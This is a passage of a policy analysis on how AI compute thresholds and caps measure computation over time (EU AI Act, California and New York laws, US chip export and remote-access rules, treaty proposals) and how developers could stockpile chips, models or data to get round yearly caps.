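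The table sorts the main texts by what they count. Besides laws and regulations, it includes a spending test that *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes and a monthly cap that the AI researcher Barnett uses as an illustration. It also includes the limits in four draft treaties or similar plans, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares.

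| Rule or proposal | What it counts | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute of one model | The model's whole life | In force |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Training compute of one model, and the developer's revenue | The model's whole life for compute, the preceding year for revenue | Enacted |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, small orders | Chips shipped to one owner | Calendar year | Never enforced, now rescinded |
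| US AI Diffusion Rule, country limits | Chips installed in one country | 2025 to 2027, with no yearly reset | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| US remote access rule | Computing capacity supplied to companies from China and some other countries | None, as the test applies at any moment | In force since November 2026 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's test | A company's spending on AI research | Prior or current calendar year | Proposal |
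| Barnett's cap | Computation | Month | Illustration |
| Treaty proposals | Training compute, and in most cases hardware speed | No reset for compute, no window for speed | Proposals |

### The European count

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

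The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes any later work the same developer does on it, even after release. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, releases it and spends another 3 × 10²⁴ on improving it a year later, the model passes the threshold, although neither stage would have passed it alone.

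The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. Developers allocate compute before training begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance. The duty to notify can therefore arise before training starts.

Because the count has no time window, a developer can't lower it by shifting activity to another period and has to change what goes into it. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. That includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes compute used for safety testing, research that only adds to people's knowledge, and failed experiments whose results the developer discards.

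The European count also leaves out the training of "parent" models used in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. Suppose a developer trains a parent with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and keeps it in-house. The developer then uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate text with the parent and 5 × 10²⁴ to train a smaller model on that text. The smaller model's count is 7 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, although about 4.7 × 10²⁵ went into producing it. This is the largest gap in the European count, because a cumulative total should include this kind of earlier computation.

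A developer could exploit it only to a limited extent. The parent would count in full if the developer put it on the market, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Distillation is also a normal way to make a model that is cheap to run, so using it is weak evidence of a developer's motives.

Synthetic data does not count toward the total if it is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. A developer could in principle lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, but competitors could then train on it too.

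The guidelines accept an estimate that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that actually used 1.1 × 10²⁵. For models near the threshold, the estimation method may matter more than any change to the training run.

### Models already on the European market

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this delay to a model's whole life, so a developer that released a model on 1 August 2025 seems to have two years to keep improving it before the duties apply.

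The delay depends on when a model was released, not when it was trained. A developer that had finished training a model above the threshold but hadn't released it by 2 August 2025 had two weeks to notify the Commission. Compute used to train older models also counts, since the guidelines don't exclude compute from before the law began.

Developers gained less by releasing early than the two-year delay suggests. The Commission could not fine developers under these rules until 2 August 2026, so those who released just after the cut-off also could not be fined in the first year. Fines can now reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

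National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and delayed the duties for many high-risk AI systems by at least 16 months, but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

### Revenue and spending in a calendar year

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's RAISE Act also combines a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold with a revenue test based on the preceding year.

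A revenue test of this kind lags behind a fast-growing company. A start-up with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not meet California's test until January 2028. A company could also delay some December invoices, but that would help only if its revenue were very close to the threshold. The more serious gap is that laboratories funded by investors may never meet a revenue test if they sell little, however large their models are.

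Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, would cover those laboratories because it is based on spending. In their illustrative wording, a law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the prior calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending removes most of the lag, since a developer planning to spend $2 billion in a year would come under the law at the start of that year.

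Measuring by calendar year still leaves developers some room to time their spending. A developer that spent $900 million in the second half of one year, $900 million in the first half of the next and nothing else in either year would have spent $1.8 billion in twelve months without meeting the test. A laboratory could not bunch all its spending this way, because it has to pay researchers every month, but chip purchases are easier to bunch together.

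It is also unclear when a chip purchase would count. Suppose a developer pays $2 billion for chips in 2027 and uses them for four years. Its spending is $2 billion in 2027 if the purchase counts when paid for, but if the cost is spread over the chips' life, it spends $500 million a year and might never cross the threshold. Lawmakers would have to choose a basis for counting spending, as the IMF does for government accounts.

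Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending test partly because training compute is hard to define. It is unclear, for example, whether repeated computation counts twice when a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, or whether all use of a model that keeps learning after release counts as training. They expect American states to answer such questions differently, and think developers may game the answers to keep models just under a threshold. The European Commission settled several of these questions eleven days after their paper appeared, but it expects its list of exclusions to change with the technology. Spending on "AI research" needs a definition too, though auditors have long experience with questions of that sort.

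### Chip quotas by the year and by the country

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The rule would have limited American chip exports to most of the world. The bureau measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

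| Limit | Total TPP | Approximate number of H100s | How the limit treats time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per owner | 26.9 million | 1,700 | Resets every calendar year |
| Licensed chips, per country | 790 million | 50,000 | One total for 2025 to 2027 |
| Approved data centre company, per country | 633 million, rising to 5,064 million | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Ceiling rises in steps until 2027 |
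| Remote access rule of 2026 | 12 million | 760 | Applies at any moment |

The small-order allowance used a fixed window that reset each January. A buyer could have taken 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January. Chips bought in earlier years did not count against the new allowance, so a buyer could have accumulated 5,100 over three years. The rule had no provision for carrying unused allowance forward, so buyers would have had the same reason to order before New Year as American agencies have to spend before their budgets expire.

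The country limits instead applied to the stock of installed chips. They did not reset, and room under them opened up only when chips failed or left the country. However, one passage of the text describes adding up the chips licensed "in a given calendar year", which is hard to reconcile with a single three-year total.

For approved data centre companies, the ceiling rose every quarter until early 2027. The bureau set the ceiling to keep each company's cluster in a country about 12 months behind the size the bureau thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. A company at its ceiling could therefore wait for the next increase. Some approved companies also had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in the United States and a list of its close partners. That is a limit on a share, like a bank's systemic score, so a company could have made room for more chips in other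 countries by buying more at home.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Shipments from 13 January onwards counted towards the country limits, while chips that had arrived earlier did not. Companies could have kept buying freely for those four months, but their purchases would have used up their country's allowance.

The rule was never properly tested. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026.

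### The capacity test that replaced it

The new rule deals with companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million TPP of capacity to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

The bureau announced the rule on 15 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect when it was published on 19 November. That left four days, enough to sign a contract but hardly enough to deliver a large order. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. Data centres already supplying such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

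Chips bought earlier are not exempt. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later starts supplying Chinese customers above the threshold, it needs a licence for that change of use too. Dividing the chips among several sites may not avoid the requirement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule adds up capacity across data centres that are connected to work as a single pool. But a customer that rented a little from each of several unconnected providers would seem to stay below the threshold at every one.

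The test has no measurement window, so it limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not how long they can use them. A data centre can let a Chinese company use 700 H100s all year without passing the threshold, but it can't offer 800 for a day. At half their rated speed, 700 H100s would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, enough to reach the EU's threshold for a single model.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold notably low and points out that the old small-order allowance was more than twice as large. The comparison is loose because the old allowance limited how much an owner could receive in a year and was not available to companies based in China, while the new threshold limits how much those companies can use at one time.

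### Proposed caps on computation

Barnett's illustrative limit is 10²¹ FLOP per month, which is very little by the standards of AI development. A single H100 running at half its rated speed would reach it in about 23 days. If each month were a fixed window, a developer could run its machines hard at the end of one month and again at the start of the next.

A cap on speed avoids that problem. A limit of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would permit the same monthly total of roughly 10²¹ FLOP, but users could not save up unused allowance or exploit the boundary between windows. It would also restrict ordinary users more, because they tend to need computing power in bursts.

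Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them set numerical limits, namely those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No level given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP of post-training | 10²² FLOP, or hardware equal to 16 H100s |
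| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

None of these limits has a monthly or yearly allowance, but a proposal that limits both total compute and speed also sets a minimum time for reaching the total. Under Aguirre's limits, a developer running at the maximum speed would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the maximum total. Under Miotti and colleagues' limits, it would need ten times as long, a little over three years. Epoch AI thinks the longest run that makes economic sense is about nine months. At Miotti and colleagues' maximum speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a run of that length would perform only about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so in practice the speed limit would hold developers to about a quarter of the total that the proposal allows.

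Whatever period a rule measures over, a regulator can only count the computation it knows about. Lower limits are harder to enforce because smaller data centres are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually identify a site with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, if nobody is trying to hide it. But 100 H100s fit in an ordinary-looking 12-metre container. Running at half speed, they would take under eight months to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

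### What developers have done near thresholds

There is no published evidence that AI developers have kept models just below a compute threshold or timed releases around a legal date. Ball and Ramakrishnan think developers may have a reason to game thresholds but give no example of one doing so. They mention OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP yet outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding. But small models are cheaper to run, so developers have a reason to make them even without a threshold.

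However, OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the European cut-off. If the company had valued the delay for existing models highly, it could presumably have launched a week earlier. This is a single case, and OpenAI may have cared more about having the model ready.

The leading developers also have little to gain from staying under the current thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as the European threshold and five times as much as the American one. To get below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, xAI would have had to cut that compute by 98%. Bunching is more likely among smaller developers, who might only need to cut a training run by a tenth to stay under a threshold.

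Even at the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, it would be hard to detect developers keeping training compute just below it. The VAT study by Liu and colleagues covered almost a million companies, but few developers train models near 10²⁵ FLOP. Those whose models stay below the threshold don't have to notify the Commission, so official records would omit the cases a researcher needs. Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to distinguish 9 × 10²⁴ from 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

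The AI industry has responded to thresholds in other ways. Nvidia, for example, made slower chips for China. Within days of the new remote access rule, Morrison Foerster was advising companies with several data centres to consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. This is lawful and may do no more than simplify compliance, but it shows how quickly advisers start to consider how a rule calculates totals.

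### Why a filter can tolerate gaming and a cap can't

Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds as a first filter, a role in which some gaming is tolerable. If a developer trims a run to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to avoid the European duties, regulators miss a model that is probably a little weaker than the ones they examine. The Commission can also correct mistakes by designating a model below the threshold, or by exempting one above it if the developer shows that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

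This defence depends on training compute being a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it still is, because developers now get much of their improvement from letting models reason for longer when answering a question. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. A filter based on training compute could miss models like that even if no one games it, so regulators need other grounds for examining a model more closely.

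A binding cap, unlike a filter, is not followed by a closer look at the model. If governments prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP because they think larger models are too dangerous to build, a developer who leaves half of a 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP run out of the count has built a model that governments meant to prevent. Developers also have a stronger incentive to evade a cap, because doing so gets them a model that competitors aren't allowed to have, rather than just saving them testing and paperwork. Gaming is therefore likely to be most common under binding caps, where it also does the most damage.

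Governments could leave a safety margin by setting a cap well below the level they consider dangerous, but this would also restrict honest developers. Three of the four treaty proposals take the less drastic step of licensing or monitoring training runs that use at least a hundredth of the prohibited amount of compute. A developer planning a run at the prohibited level would have to hide or relabel 99% of its compute to escape attention altogether. Licensing and monitoring would not protect against a model finished before the treaty takes effect, unless the treaty also applies to existing models.

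## Calculations: what a developer could carry into a compute window

No government has capped how much computation an AI developer may do in a year, so nobody has observed developers preparing for such a cap. This section therefore calculates what they could gain by preparing. The results depend on assumptions about chips, software and accounting, some of which are very uncertain.

### Ten thousand chips and a yearly cap

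Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's rated speed. Together they perform about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day and 1.26 × 10²⁶ a year. A law then caps the developer's training at 10²⁵ FLOP per calendar year. The chips would reach that cap in 29 days.

The developer wants to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it starts on 3 December and finishes on 29 January, half of the run falls in each year, and each half is within that year's cap. The run would exceed a rolling twelve-month cap, because all of it takes place within 58 days.

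However, the rolling cap would only make the developer wait about eleven months between the two halves. Neither kind of window limits how large a model can eventually become, because the developer can save the model and add another 10²⁵ FLOP every year.

The developer gains far more by acting before the cap takes effect. If it trains one model at full rate for the preceding year and adds 10²⁵ FLOP once the cap applies, the model's total training compute is 1.36 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 13.6 times the yearly cap. A competitor that began training when the cap took effect would need more than 13 years of allowances to match that total.

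The size of this head start depends on how many chips the developer has.

| Chips | Time to use up the yearly cap | Computation possible in the year before, in yearly caps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 12.6 |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 126 |
| 1.5 million | Under 5 hours | About 1,900 |

The last row is the size of the largest known AI data centre, which is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A small developer that the cap barely restricts would gain little from a year's warning, but the largest developers could do more computation before the window opens than the cap would allow in centuries.

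### How long chips stay useful

Under the condition for early purchase, whether stockpiling a good is profitable depends largely on how fast it loses value. Chips wear out slowly. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the American supercomputer Titan, counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 processors over nearly seven years, or roughly 3.5% a year. Newer chips run hotter and may fail more often. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%.

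Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a much shorter useful life of one to three years, relying partly on an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the architect's claim to an interview excerpt that an anonymous investor had posted on social media. By contrast, operators of the French supercomputer Jean Zay use its processors intensively for five to six years and then more lightly for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

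Chips become obsolete faster than they break. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, so a chip bought today provides about two-thirds of the computing power that the same money will buy in a year. If interest and storage each cost 5% a year, keeping a chip idle for a year saves money only if the limit would raise the cost of computing power by more than 64%. If the limit stopped the developer from buying newer chips, the calculation would count failures instead of obsolescence, and the figure would be between 14% and 21%.

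Second-hand prices suggest a similar rate of decline. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that by March 2026 Nvidia's A100 had lost 84% of its value since its release in 2020, or about 27% a year. The older V100 had lost more than 99% since 2018 and was selling for $60. But these prices come from a market where anyone could buy a better chip. In 2026 a shortage kept demand for older H100s high, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and a limit on chip purchases would also create a shortage.

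### How long a trained model stays ahead

A trained model costs almost nothing to store and never wears out, but it loses value as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an even higher figure.

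These rates determine how long the developer's head start would last. The table assumes that a competitor trains a new model from scratch with the latest methods and one year's allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP. It shows when that model would match the developer's model, built with 1.36 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Source of estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Value of a stored FLOP after a year | Time until the competitor catches up |
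|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report, low end | 2 times | 50% | 3.8 years |
| Safety report, high end | 6 times | 17% | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 10% | 1.1 years |
| MIRI's high estimate | 60 times | 2% | 8 months |

So a stockpile worth more than 13 years of allowances might keep its owner ahead for only one or two years. But the estimates are poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tracked how much compute successive models needed to reach the same ability and found yearly improvements of 2 to 400 times, but its authors consider this method quite unreliable. Many of the gains also come from training small models on the output of larger ones, which a competitor could do only with access to a larger model. And if the cap slowed research, the stored model would stay ahead for longer than it would at past rates of progress.

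Under the early-purchase condition, a tenfold yearly improvement makes a model expensive to stockpile. With interest at 5% and no storage cost, performing a FLOP a year early makes sense only if a FLOP inside the window is worth at least 10.5 times its ordinary cost. With a twofold improvement, the figure is 2.1 times. Stockpiling would often make sense even at the tenfold rate, because developers can sell access to a model from the day they finish it. They would have trained many of these models anyway, and the cap would only give them a reason to train sooner or for longer.

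### Building on an old model

The calculation so far treats all the old computation as useful to the finished model. Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) offers a way to relax that assumption. In its model, the effective compute behind a new system is

A = C + α × A₀

Here C is the computation spent now, A₀ is the effective compute behind the previous model, and α is the share of A₀ that the developer reuses. α ranges from 0, which is equivalent to starting from scratch, to 1, which means that nothing is lost.

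Epoch AI concluded that reuse brings little benefit, but that conclusion depends on training budgets growing quickly. When budgets grow 4.2-fold a year, all earlier runs together equal only about 30% of the new one, so even perfect reuse adds only that much. If budgets grew by only 1.3 times a year, perfect reuse would multiply effective compute about fourfold. A fixed cap stops growth altogether, which makes old models more valuable than they have been while the industry was growing. The developer with 12.6 caps' worth of earlier training would have 7.3 caps' worth of effective compute after the first capped year if it could reuse half of the old work, and 2.3 if it could reuse a tenth.

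How much a developer could reuse is uncertain. It can continue training the old model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, but this ties it to the old design and may mean missing later improvements. It can instead train a new model on the old one's output, which lets it change the design, but it must then spend compute teaching the new model things the old one had already learned.

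Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, collected experimental results on both approaches. In one set of experiments on systems that learn by trial and error, reusing earlier work cut the compute needed to match the old system by a factor of 10 to 15, but cut the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5. Developers can also enlarge an existing model and train the larger version, which saves 20–76% of the compute needed to train from scratch. With the largest saving, a developer could use a yearly allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP to achieve what would otherwise take about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Recycling Pretrained Checkpoints* proposes a way to enlarge models so that developers can recover some of the compute they have already spent on them.

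### Machine-written training data

A developer can also use its chips before the window opens to write text for later training. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (one of its adjustable numbers) to write a token (a word or piece of a word), and about six to learn from one. Leading models seem to train on around 15 trillion tokens (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

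Training a model with 100 billion parameters on that much text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just within the yearly cap. Generating the text with a model of the same size would take another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and push the total over the cap. With a model ten times larger, generating the text alone would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or three years of allowances. Before the cap takes effect, the 10,000 chips could do that in about three months, or somewhat longer in practice because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

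Text written in advance also lets the developer use any model design that comes along later. The text would presumably lose value as better models became available to write a replacement, but there is no good estimate of how quickly. It is also unclear how far such text can substitute for human writing. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes most of the recent progress in the first stage of training to better data, but does not test whether machine-written text can be added to a collection without making the resulting model worse.

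### Research that fits under a tight cap

Knowledge of how to train models is the easiest thing to carry over, since it stays with a developer's staff and in its code. It would be especially valuable if the cap prevented competitors from doing the same research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested whether a cap would do that. He catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute the researchers had used to develop each one.

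About half of the 36 would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. About half would also have been possible with hardware no faster than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computation in total, though some needed many chips at once. For example, researchers tested ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many processors, on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

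The cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in the worked example is far looser. The experiments behind the transformer, the design nearly all current language models use, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the 10,000 chips would perform in ten seconds. But among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical one will need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, a tenth of the yearly cap, and developers would have to choose between research and training models to sell.

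Barnett's figures leave out much of the compute used. Papers report the experiments that worked, but not the failed attempts or the later tests at full scale. The catalogue also omits secret methods used by companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and everything developed for the later stages of training, where much recent progress has occurred. But researchers had no reason to save compute, and under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon poor ideas sooner. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically.

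The count also treats every innovation as equally important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to one change, the move from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers. That supports Barnett's conclusion in one respect, because the transformer took so little compute to develop. But the advantage of transformers grows with scale, from about 6 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in the same paper.

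If other important methods behave similarly, researchers can't learn their true value from small experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that researchers would have to test such a method at many scales. A developer that ran experiments at 10²⁶ FLOP before the cap would know which methods work at that size, and competitors couldn't legally repeat the experiments in a single year. This knowledge would matter most after the cap ended, because until then the developer couldn't train a new model at that scale in one year either.

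### What counts as training

All these calculations assume that everyone agrees on what counts toward the total. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways a developer could get a more capable model without raising the count: fine-tuning, reusing a model, enlarging it, and using more computation each time someone runs it. They wrote about thresholds, and some of their remedies would work badly under a yearly cap.

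Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model, and it usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting it only when its total exceeds 15% of the original compute. They chose 15% because, under a well-known formula relating compute to performance, 14.4% more compute is the smallest increase that reliably produces a measurable improvement. The exemption spares thousands of small developers who adapt other people's models. But for the model trained at full rate before the cap, 15% of the original compute is 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost two years' allowance. If a yearly cap used the same exemption, the developers with the largest stockpiled models could do the most uncounted training.

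Reuse raises the question of whether to count the "teacher", or parent model, in distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos are particularly concerned about developers that never release the teacher and sell only the smaller model. They suggest applying the rules to the smaller model whenever its teacher was above the threshold. Alternatively, regulators could lower the threshold about tenfold for reused models, since reuse can cut compute by roughly that much. With a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the lower threshold would leave the developer 10²⁴ FLOP a year for such models, or about three days on its 10,000 chips.

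*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer uses for a project, including teacher models, machine-written data and abandoned versions. It criticises the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers leave out abandoned versions. If the developer in the example trained four versions of a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and kept the best, it would have used half of its allowance by the Forum's method and twice its allowance by the paper's. The paper also cites DeepSeek's statement that DeepSeek-V3 cost less than $6 million to train, a figure that left out the cost of the teacher model used to improve it.

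They would exempt models and data that a developer gets free from others, because anyone can use them and nobody can reliably trace the compute behind them. A developer could exploit this by publishing a half-finished model and treating it as a free resource. They therefore suggest counting the compute behind a developer's own releases from, say, the six months before a project began. Under a yearly cap, six months would be too short to catch a model published early in the year before the cap started. Publishing the model would also help competitors, though, as with synthetic data.

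Even under this approach, it is unclear how to count basic research, which may contribute to several models or to none. A cap on all of a developer's computation would remove the need to decide which model an operation belonged to. But it would also cover the computation used to serve customers, so a popular product could use up the allowance even if the developer trained no models.

### Computation at the time of use

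If the cap covers only training, a developer can use more compute on each answer instead. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can make up for using about 100 times less in training. The benefit usually levels off after that, except in mathematics and coding. They warn that the underlying experiments weren't designed to measure such savings.

By that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 1,000 times as much computation per answer. A model with 100 billion parameters normally needs about half a second of one chip's time to write a 1,000-token answer. With 1,000 times the computation, it would need more than eight minutes, and the 10,000 chips could produce 1.7 million answers a day instead of 1.7 billion. That might be acceptable for scientific research or finding flaws in software,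 but it would be far too expensive for a free chatbot.

Caputo doubts that the European threshold covers this computation, because the law counts compute used for "training" and including it would stretch that word quite far. In practice, training is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference. In *AI cannibalism*, Gwern describes how a model can try many answers to a hard problem until it finds a correct one, which the developer then uses to train the next model. A regulator watching the machines do this couldn't tell whether they were serving a customer or preparing training data, because they might be doing both.

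### When the cap ends

Chips that a cap leaves idle can be used for training as soon as the cap ends. Many people who oppose pausing AI development worry about this "overhang", the gap between what developers are doing and what they could quickly do if allowed.

Suppose the cap lasts three years and the developer spends as much on chips each year as it spent on its first 10,000. With performance per dollar rising by 49% a year, it would end up with the equivalent of about 80,000 of the original chips. It could then perform 10²⁷ FLOP in the first year after the cap, 100 times what it was allowed the year before. If it bought no more chips, its original 10,000 could still perform about ten times the yearly cap, allowing for failures.

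Better chips alone would contribute much less to the jump than some people expect. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI has measured, a billion dollars would buy 3.3 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated that it would buy 64 times as much, by assuming a fourfold improvement every year. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown faster than the rate Epoch AI measured, by 2.5 times a year, and would be nearly 16 times as large after three years if that growth continued. The size of any jump therefore depends mainly on whether companies keep spending on chips they aren't allowed to use for training.

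AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* argues that a pause would reduce demand for AI chips, drive away investors and talented staff, and probably last longer than planned, because governments rarely repeal restrictions completely. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote it, looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case where progress stopped for outside reasons and then caught up. The closest match was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, then rose very rapidly for two years once drivers could use jet engines, but did not quite return to its earlier trend.

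The search is useful evidence, but the lack of examples may only reflect how rarely laws have halted a technology while its main input kept improving. The nuclear moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is arguably one such case, but the evidence from it is mixed, because testing surged afterwards even though American weapons development had declined.

Demand for chips would probably stay higher under a cap on training alone than under a cap on all computation. With only training capped, developers would still buy chips to serve customers, and could switch many of them to training on the day the cap ended. With all computation capped, they would have little reason to buy more chips than they could use, unless they knew when the cap would end.

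Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes for overhang*, argues that a jump requires the cap to end suddenly and progress to be able to catch up with where it would have been without the cap. He doubts that it could catch up fully, because developers learn from each generation of models how to build the next. For example, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. One commenter raised the opposite possibility, that a cap would push researchers to find more efficient methods, some of which would also work at larger scales.

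Most software improvements would give developers better models from the same 10²⁵ FLOP during the cap, so they would not add to the jump at the end. The exceptions are methods whose benefits grow with scale. If the research on transformers is a good guide, these could be important, and developers would get the added benefit from them when the cap ended, along with the extra chips.

A jump would not necessarily make a pause harmful overall. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that resumes after a pause with more compute and passes through the later stages of development faster than it otherwise would, so it has each dangerous AI model for less time. A pause reduces the total risk if it starts before the break-even point, which is the thirteenth month of the period modelled. But this result assumes that passing through a stage quickly creates no more total risk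 than passing through it slowly. People who worry about overhang, such as the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, think very fast development would be especially dangerous because researchers and governments would have less time to notice problems and respond.

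## Rules designed to limit stockpiling, and how they have worked

For decades, tax, trade and banking officials have written rules to discourage people from buying early or timing their activity to avoid a limit. Some of these rules change the period over which activity is measured, while others cover goods acquired before the limit began. Few have been properly tested, because governments usually introduce them together with the limit they protect, leaving researchers no period in which the limit applied without the rule.

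### Rolling windows

A rolling window stops people from using two allowances back to back, as an airline pilot might by flying heavily just before and after New Year. It takes more work to run than a fixed window because someone has to recalculate the total every month. The VAT study by Liu and colleagues had no calendar-year test to compare with the rolling one, so the case for rolling windows rests more on arithmetic than on evidence.

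Lawmakers who chose a rolling window for computation would have to decide whether the count starts at zero. The developer in the worked example has 10,000 chips that perform 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in any twelve months, it could use its whole allowance in the first 29 days if the count started at zero. If the count included the year before the law, the developer would start at 12.6 times the cap and couldn't train again for about 336 days, until enough of the old computation dropped out of the total.

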